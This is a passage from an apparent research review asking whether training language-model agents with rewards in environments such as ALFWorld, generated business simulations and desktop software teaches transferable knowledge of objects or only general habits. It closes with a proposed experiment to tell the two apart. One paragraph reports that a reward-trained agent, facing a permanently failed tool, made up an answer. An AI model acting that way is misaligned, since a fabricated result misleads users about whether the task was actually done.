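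Training the model to reproduce the exact wording of the environment's replies lowered its average success on ALFWorld from 13.0% to 2.8%. Later training with task rewards raised success no higher than training with task rewards alone. Learning to predict text about an environment therefore doesn't automatically give a model knowledge it can act on.

### Unfamiliar kinds of task

In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on generated environments whose rules it had to discover. Their program picks a mathematical problem, such as when to order stock, and solves it. A language model then turns the problem into a small business that the agent runs through software tools. In the stock example, the agent can see prices and a forecast but not the true demand. It can use turns to gather information, but stock bought too early takes up space, and the agent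 can't recover a lost sale.

The reward compares the agent's result $u$ with the best possible result $u^*$ and the result $u_0$ of a simple default policy:

$$r = \frac{u - u_0}{u^* - u_0}$$

Values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 as 1. If the default earns 100, the best policy 200 and the agent 180, the reward is 0.8.

Training Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on three families of problem raised its average score on five families from 0.204 to 0.815. The five probably include the three used in training, so the average overstates how well the agent does on unfamiliar ones. But it improved on all eight families left out of training, some of which involved different kinds of decisions or observations. In a simulation of running an online shop for a year, it ended with 3.4 times the balance it reached before training. It gained 2.84 points on ten groups of function-calling tests. These environments differ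 from the training ones much more than ALFWorld's new rooms differ from its old ones.

The improvement on real desktop and web software comes from a much broader mixture of training. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* presents models with 9, 35 and 397 billion parameters. The largest outperformed Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3, which have more than a trillion parameters, on a desktop benchmark, a web benchmark and two tests of finding controls in screenshots. Comparing successive stages of training is more useful here, since the stages start from the same model. At all three sizes, imitating long workflows and then learning from rewards improved results on desktop and web tasks.

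Other researchers wrote the benchmark tasks, so the skills carried over to tasks the NorthCUA team hadn't written. The software may have been familiar, though, because the training covered dozens of applications and included rebuilt versions of reference websites. A model could do well on a new spreadsheet task because it had already trained extensively in that spreadsheet program. To test transfer to new applications, developers would have to keep some programs out of every training stage and report scores on those programs separately.

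Some evidence suggests that reward training organises tools by application. *Toolcompass* (2026) found that in a model trained on AppWorld's imitation apps, activations for tool calls grouped mainly by app, even when tools in different apps did the same job. This could make it harder for the model to apply what it learns in one app to another. But the grouping isn't evidence that the model's concepts fail to refer, because a message and a payment are different things even if an agent can "send" both.

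### Questions about the same objects

If acting had taught a model about objects, we might expect it to answer questions about them better. Aissi and colleagues tested this with two sets of questions about the household environment. The model had to choose the best object for a task in the first set, and read a record of an attempt and count the objects in a place in the second. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

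| Training | Best object | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 8.8 |
| Rewards, one format | 49.0 | 13.4 |
| Rewards, four formats | 50.2 | 25.3 |
| Rewards, plus matching states across formats | 63.2 | 51.6 |

Rewards in one format made the models far better at the tasks but hardly changed their answers about which object to use. Adding an objective that rewarded treating two descriptions of a situation as alike made a large difference, so the improvement may come more from that objective than from acting. Training a model on that objective without task rewards would help settle this.

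The questions were also in a format the models hadn't trained on, and these models did worse whenever the format changed. A model might therefore have learned which object to use without being able to answer a question about it, just as many people can tie a shoelace but struggle to explain how. The poor answers show that the knowledge didn't carry over to language, but it could still be in the internal states the models use to choose actions.

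RWML slightly lowered scores on general tests. After training on household chores, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 77.3% to 74.9% on a broad knowledge test and from 32.8% to 28.8% on hard science questions. Qwen3-8B, trained on customer service, lost about a point or less on most tests. These tests don't cover mugs or airline bookings, so they can't show whether the models learned anything about those. The results do suggest that learning to act didn't improve the models' understanding of language in general.

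Shen and colleagues made a closer comparison by giving models the same problem in two forms. In one, the prompt stated everything, and in the other, the model had to use tools to find the details. Before training, models did much better on the written form. Training greatly improved their tool use but only preserved their ability to solve the written problems. We would expect this if the models had learned how to find information and act on it but had gained little new knowledge of stock or prices.

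### Knowledge of objects or general habits?

An agent could do better in new software just because training made it more careful. Checking whether an action worked, retrying after an error and gathering information before an irreversible step help with almost any object. An agent with these habits would be more likely to send the invoice to the right Dana in an unfamiliar mail program, even if it had learned nothing about invoices, mail or people.

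The hidden-dynamics results fit this explanation best. The agent improved on families of problems whose rules it had never encountered, so facts about particular objects can't have helped much. Habits can also carry over to situations where they do harm. When a necessary tool failed permanently and no alternative existed, Lv and colleagues' reward-trained agent noted that the tool seemed unavailable and then made up an answer. It had apparently learned to always give an answer because every training task had a solution.

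Habits such as writing out predictions don't fully explain the gains. SPA's training on Sokoban gave the model plenty of practice at describing a state and predicting the next one, which should also help in FrozenLake, but its score there didn't rise. In RWML, a control model received the same data and the same amount of training but was rewarded for any prediction in the right format. Its success rate on household chores rose only from 13.0% to 15.1%, compared with 32.6% when predictions had to be accurate.

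The control doesn't rule out the habit of paying close attention to the current observation, which accurate prediction requires and which would help with any task. After RWML, the share of household actions that were invalid or wasteful fell from 59% to 39%, which could reflect more careful reading as well as better knowledge of where things are. In one example, the trained model correctly expected a knife to be on the countertop, which seems to be knowledge of an object, though the model could have learned it from text.

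To separate the two explanations, researchers could teach copies of a model different facts while giving them the same opportunities to form habits. Suppose mail program A locks an invoice after someone has sent it, whereas program B locks one when it is ready to send. Either rule is plausible, so the model can't have learned from pretraining which one applies. The copies train on the same tasks, each in one of the two programs, and have to learn what the lock means there.

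The researchers would then test both copies in redesigned versions of both programs, with new command names and the word "locked" in place of the padlock icon. The agent would know which program it was using, but not which rule the program followed. Given one locked and one unlocked invoice, it would have to send the one that hadn't gone out yet. It would get one attempt and have no way to check, so it couldn't find the answer just by being careful.

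Let $S_{ij}$ be the success rate of a copy trained in program $i$ and tested on a version that follows the rule of program $j$. To make the comparison fair, half of the redesigned versions of each program would keep its old rule and half would switch to the other program's, without telling the agent. The effect of knowing the old rule is

$$K = \frac{S_{AA} + S_{BB} - S_{AB} - S_{BA}}{2}$$

A habit that helps equally in all four cases does not change $K$. If both copies choose correctly half the time in every case, $K$ is zero. If each chooses correctly 80% of the time under its old rule and 20% of the time under the other, $K$ is 60 percentage points. The failures are as useful as the successes because they show the copy applying what it learned about locked invoices where that no longer holds.

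The researchers could also ask each copy, without letting it act, whether a locked invoice in the program it trained on has already been sent. If it chose the right files but answered no better than chance, it could use what it had learned to act but not to answer questions. If it also answered correctly, acting would have taught it a fact it could use in language, although a sceptic could still ask whether the fact was about invoices or only about the word "locked".
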